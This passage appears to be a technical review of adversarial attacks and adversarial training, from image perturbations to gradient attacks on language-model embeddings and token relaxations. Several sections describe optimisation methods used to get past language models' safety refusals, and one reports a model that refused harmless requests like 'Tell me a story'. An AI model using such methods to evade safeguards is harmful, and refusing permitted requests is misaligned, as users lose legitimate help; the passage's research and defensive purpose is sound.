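δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)),

where f is the model, y the correct label and L the model's error. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient ∇ₓL, so every value moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever increases the error.

A linear classifier shows why this works so well. Suppose it labels a 32×32 colour image "cat" if the following score is positive and "dog" if it is negative:

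score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b.

The image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, an attack that moves every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction shifts the score by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

A cat image that scored 0.5 now scores −0.46, so the classifier calls it a dog, though no single value has changed visibly. (This assumes every value has room to move, which isn't true of pure black or white.) The attack is strong because it makes thousands of tiny changes that all push the score the same way. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, most of them would cancel out, and with weights of equal size the score would typically shift by only about 0.017.

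A neural network isn't linear, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide further away. PGD, the attack that CAPGD adapts to tables, therefore takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

δₖ₊₁ = Π(δₖ + α · gₖ).

α is the step size and Π is the projection back into T(x). The direction gₖ is the sign of the gradient when p = ∞, or the gradient scaled to length 1 when p = 2. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the p = 2 version and the fast gradient sign method for language models, where the same formulas apply to vectors that represent words.

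Projection is simple for images. Suppose a stored pixel value starts at 250 and a few steps raise it to 261. Clipping to the distance limit of 8 lowers it to 258, and clipping to the pixel range lowers it to 255. When p = ∞, this clipping is the whole projection, whereas CAPGD also had to recalculate a loan's instalment whenever the loan amount changed.

### Two kinds of search space

The set T(x) has no holes, because any blend of two images in it is also in it. Saving the result as a file requires rounding each value to a whole number, which moves it by at most half a step out of 255. In the example above, rounding could change the score by at most 0.06.

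The strings of a grammar have none of these conveniences:

| | Images in a norm ball | Strings in the calculator's grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Blending two valid inputs | Gives a valid image | No string lies halfway between `3+45` and `(7)` |
| Repairing an invalid input | Clip each value | Replace part of the derivation tree |
| Choosing the next change | Follow the gradient | Try a change and look at the result |
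| Smallest possible change | One step in one value | One character, as in `3+45` to `3+95` |

The last row matters most for an attack. Changing `3+45` to `3+95` alters one character and keeps the string valid, but it changes the right answer from 48 to 98. As with English sentences, the number of edits is a poor guide to whether the original label is still correct.

Distance is a more useful guide for images, but it doesn't guarantee that the label stays correct either. Suppose a model has to pick the darker of two grey squares with stored values of 120 and 130. A perturbation of eight steps can change them to 128 and 122, which reverses the correct answer. Something similar happens with photographs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier research on small images in which accuracy under attack levelled off near 90% as models and datasets grew,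 partly because some of the altered images also fooled people.

The ball also leaves out many changes that preserve the label. Moving a picture of a black-and-white fence one pixel to the left can turn black pixels white, a change far beyond any usual limit, but the picture still shows a fence. The same paper cites a study in which shifting an image's hue and saturation reduced classifiers' accuracy to below 10%. A model that resists every perturbation in the ball may still fail on such changes.

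### How well image classifiers resist these attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 186 models from a public leaderboard that tests each one with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The best model in each category scored:

| Images | Limit on changes | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
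|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32×32, ten classes) | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Straight-line distance of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (32×32, 100 classes) | 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The second test is easier than the first. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 shifts the input a straight-line distance of about 1.74, more than three times what the second test allows.

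Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The leaderboard's models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images in the 8/255 category, and 8.52 points less accurate on unaltered ImageNet images, than conventionally trained models of the same or a similar design. The CIFAR-10 figure is approximate because 55 of its 96 comparisons used models of a similar design rather than the same one. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

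A robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four ImageNet models on the same 1,000 photographs. The best model reached 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. All four scored higher under 100 steps of PGD alone, by 1.6 to 4.3 points. An attack stronger than AutoAttack might lower the figures further.

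Models that behave randomly need a different test, because a single gradient may mislead the attacker. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for such a model on CIFAR-10, under a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random runs. This is 5.34 points above the best earlier result under that test, but it is hard to compare with the 75.28% in the table because the tests differ.

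Reznik and colleagues also tested whether robust models categorize images as people do. They searched the settings of an image generator for 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time. The design made this likely, because exactly one of two disagreeing models can match a person's choice, so the average must be 50%. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. Those models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Stability within a norm ball evidently doesn't make a model categorize images as people do.

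### Turning tokens into continuous quantities

Gradients are so efficient that researchers have tried to use them on text. One approach replaces each token with a point that can move smoothly. For a vocabulary of three tokens, `3`, `4` and `+`, the usual notation represents `3` as (1, 0, 0), `4` as (0, 1, 0) and `+` as (0, 0, 1). The relaxed version allows any vector with nonnegative entries that sum to 1. These vectors form a simplex, in this case a triangle with a token at each corner. The point (0.5, 0.5, 0) is halfway between `3` and `4`.

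A language model can process such a point because it works with vectors, looking up one for each token, called the token's embedding. For a point inside the triangle, it can use the weighted average of the three embeddings.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, use this relaxation to study ways of getting past models' safeguards, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that goal. Suppose a gradient step leads to (0.9, 0.5, −0.1), which is outside the triangle. The projection finds the nearest point in the triangle by subtracting the same amount from every entry and replacing any negative results with zero. The amount must make the final entries add up to 1. Here it is 0.2, which gives (0.7, 0.3, 0).

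The projection tends to produce zeros, which rules out some tokens. A second projection favours points near a corner by limiting the Gini index,

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where the pᵢ are the entries of the point. The index is 0 at a corner and 0.42 at (0.7, 0.3, 0). Finally, the method rounds to the token with the largest entry, here `3`. It evaluates the rounded sequence after every step and keeps the best one, so a mixture that works only before rounding can't win.

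Rounding to the corners of the simplex always produces a sequence of tokens, but the resulting string may not be valid. For example, `3`, `+` and `+` are each valid tokens, but the calculator's grammar doesn't allow `3++`. The simplex doesn't represent the rules that link one position to the next, or the meaning of the text.

The other approach perturbs the embeddings directly, without using the simplex. Xhonneux and colleagues add a perturbation δᵢ to each token's embedding and require ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε for every i. This constraint again defines a norm ball, and PGD works in it much as it does for images. But almost no point in the ball is the embedding of a real token.

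### Why rounding back to tokens loses the effect

Gradient ascent on embeddings can reach a maximum that is far from any token. Suppose each embedding is a single number e, the vocabulary has one token at −1 and another at 1, and the attacker wants to maximise 1 − e². The maximum is at e = 0, where the score is 1, but rounding to either token gives a score of 0.

If the perturbation is small, rounding to the nearest token may restore the original text. Liu and colleagues used one step of PGD, with a limit of 0.1, to perturb the input embeddings for six language tasks, then replaced each perturbed embedding with the nearest token. No token changed in any task. Embedding perturbations can still do a lot of damage. In another test by Liu and colleagues, PGD reduced a model's average score across the six tasks from 53.15 to 32.34.

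Larger changes run into a different difficulty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, trained a single vector v to change a model's behaviour, then replaced it with the token

t* = argmin over t of ‖v − g(t)‖₂,

where g(t) is the embedding of token t. After this replacement, the loss, which measures how far the model is from the intended behaviour, typically returned to its level before training. The researchers looked for a way round this:

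- **Blending two solutions.** They trained two successful vectors and tested points on the line between them. The loss was low near both ends, so small shifts did no harm. After rounding, it was high everywhere on the line, including at the ends.
- **Adding noise during training.** They hoped that a vector trained to withstand random noise would also withstand rounding. Training still worked when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, about ten times the spread of the model's own embedding values, but rounding destroyed the effect as before.
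- **Rounding during training.** They replaced the vector with the nearest token every 300 steps and carried on from there. The loss jumped each time, and the jumps didn't shrink.

Other ways of measuring the nearest token didn't help either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that rounding moves the vector further than it can tolerate. This seems odd, since the vector tolerated a great deal of noise. One possible explanation is that, as with the linear classifier, random changes mostly cancel out, whereas a change of the same size in one particular direction can have a large effect. The step from v to the nearest token may be in such a direction. The plotted experiments cover one model, with ten test examples, so they don't prove that rounding always fails.

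A soft prompt is a set of trained vectors that takes the place of written instructions. Replacing the vectors with the nearest words doesn't always fail completely. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested this on a model that reads images and text. On the six datasets where the words beat the baseline, they kept about 33% of the soft prompt's gain. Including the datasets where they didn't would presumably lower that share.

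Trained vectors can also do things that are hard to match with words. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), adding 20 continuous vectors to a prompt made one small model answer in German for 29 of 30 prompts and another for 28. A search over 20 real tokens did worse. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a soft prompt to make a model imitate a version of itself with further training in mathematics. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' output probabilities. Written instructions with the same intent closed at most 2.1%, though better instructions may exist. Results from continuous inputs therefore may not show what an attacker restricted to text could achieve.

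### Training on examples that could never occur

An invalid example might still be useful for training. The standard form of adversarial training looks for model parameters θ that minimise the error on the worst perturbation of each example:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)].

Training repeats the inner search many times, so its speed matters. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much longer valid examples take to generate. For malware, PGD produced a feature vector in 0.002 seconds. AIMED, an attack that edits real Windows programs and checks that they still work, took 45.3 seconds, or 22,650 times as long. The difference was much smaller for botnet traffic (0.12 seconds against 0.95) and text (0.15 against 0.7).

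The researchers trained models on cheap, unrealistic examples and attacked them with realistic ones. For text, the cheap examples contained typos, such as "pKorly executed comedy", while the realistic attack was TextFooler's synonym replacement. For botnet traffic, the cheap attack was PGD, none of whose examples obeyed the known rules for network flows. The realistic attack, FENCE, was designed to obey them. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack:

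| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

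Examples that took little compute to generate were a complete substitute on botnet traffic, a partial one on text and practically useless on malware. Even MoEvA2's examples, which satisfied every rule the researchers had written down, didn't help on malware (75.8%).

Training and testing with the same attack gives the realistic examples an advantage. Testing the text models with a second synonym attack partly addressed this. On the tweets, training on typos raised accuracy under that attack from 18.5% to 28.0%, and training on TextFooler's examples raised it to 45.0%, so the benefit wasn't limited to one attack.

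Two of the three results need some caution. Calling TextFooler "realistic" is generous, since people in the study by Morris and colleagues often thought it had changed a review's meaning. A model trained on its output may learn labels that no longer fit the text. For botnet traffic, the 100% figures cover only malicious flows, so a detector that flagged everything would score just as well. The measure of ordinary performance used here ignores the detector's threshold, so it can't rule out an increase in false alarms.

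To look for an explanation, Dyrmishi and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the directions of the low-compute and realistic changes to the same input. The similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnet traffic and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. On the Neris data, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. The malware attacks also differed in the size of their changes. AIMED moved a program, on average, about 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless program, while PGD moved it 0.02 times that distance.

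This explanation fits the extreme cases better than the intermediate one. The changes to text were about as well aligned as those to botnet traffic, but the protection for text was only partial. The researchers found that TextFooler's examples were more spread out, so training on typos may have left some regions uncovered. The training procedures also differed. The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so the PGD examples came from a separate neural network and may have targeted weaknesses that the forest didn't have.

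Generating more cheap examples didn't make up for their faults. Four times as many brought no further benefit for text or malware.

### Training language models in embedding space

The evidence from language models is more favourable to adversarial examples that take little computation to produce. Xhonneux and colleagues trained models to keep refusing harmful requests under attack by perturbing the embeddings, which took 20 passes through the model for each example. An earlier method that searched for real tokens during training took 2,570. Over a whole training run, their approach needed at least 299 times less computation than the earlier method.

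Training with perturbed embeddings improved average robustness against three attacks that use real text on all five small models tested, which had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. On Zephyr-7B, the most informative comparison, one of the attacks succeeded 40% of the time after the earlier token-based training and 10% after the embedding-based training. A variant of the new method stopped every attack on Phi-3-mini. In a test on Gemma, the same fine-tuning without perturbations brought no improvement, so the perturbations were responsible for the gain there.

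However, one attack often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B under the main version of the method. The tests also used only 40 requests. An attack that succeeds 7% of the time would fail on all 40 in about one of every 18 such tests, so a perfect defense score is weaker evidence than it looks.

Training on real tokens does not guarantee that a model learns which requests to refuse, either. The model from the earlier method refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". Its training data consisted largely of harmful commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse the imperative form itself. Xhonneux and colleagues saw some of this in their own models, but those models refused far fewer harmless requests.

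These results are surprising given the rounding problem. The perturbations were between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, probably too small to change any token after rounding, so the models improved against altered text without training on any. An attacker needs a string that someone can type, but a defender can train on any example that pushes the model towards the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues also found that perturbing embeddings during training raised a model's average score under five attacks from 37.47 to 43.23. But four of the five attacks also perturbed embeddings, so that average is weak evidence about attacks that use valid text.

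Whichever examples a developer trains on, the test inputs must be valid, but the test set can be fairly small. In the malware experiment, training on 1,500 easily generated examples did not help. A developer who sees the same result on a few hundred valid test inputs has good reason to produce realistic training examples instead of more easily generated ones.
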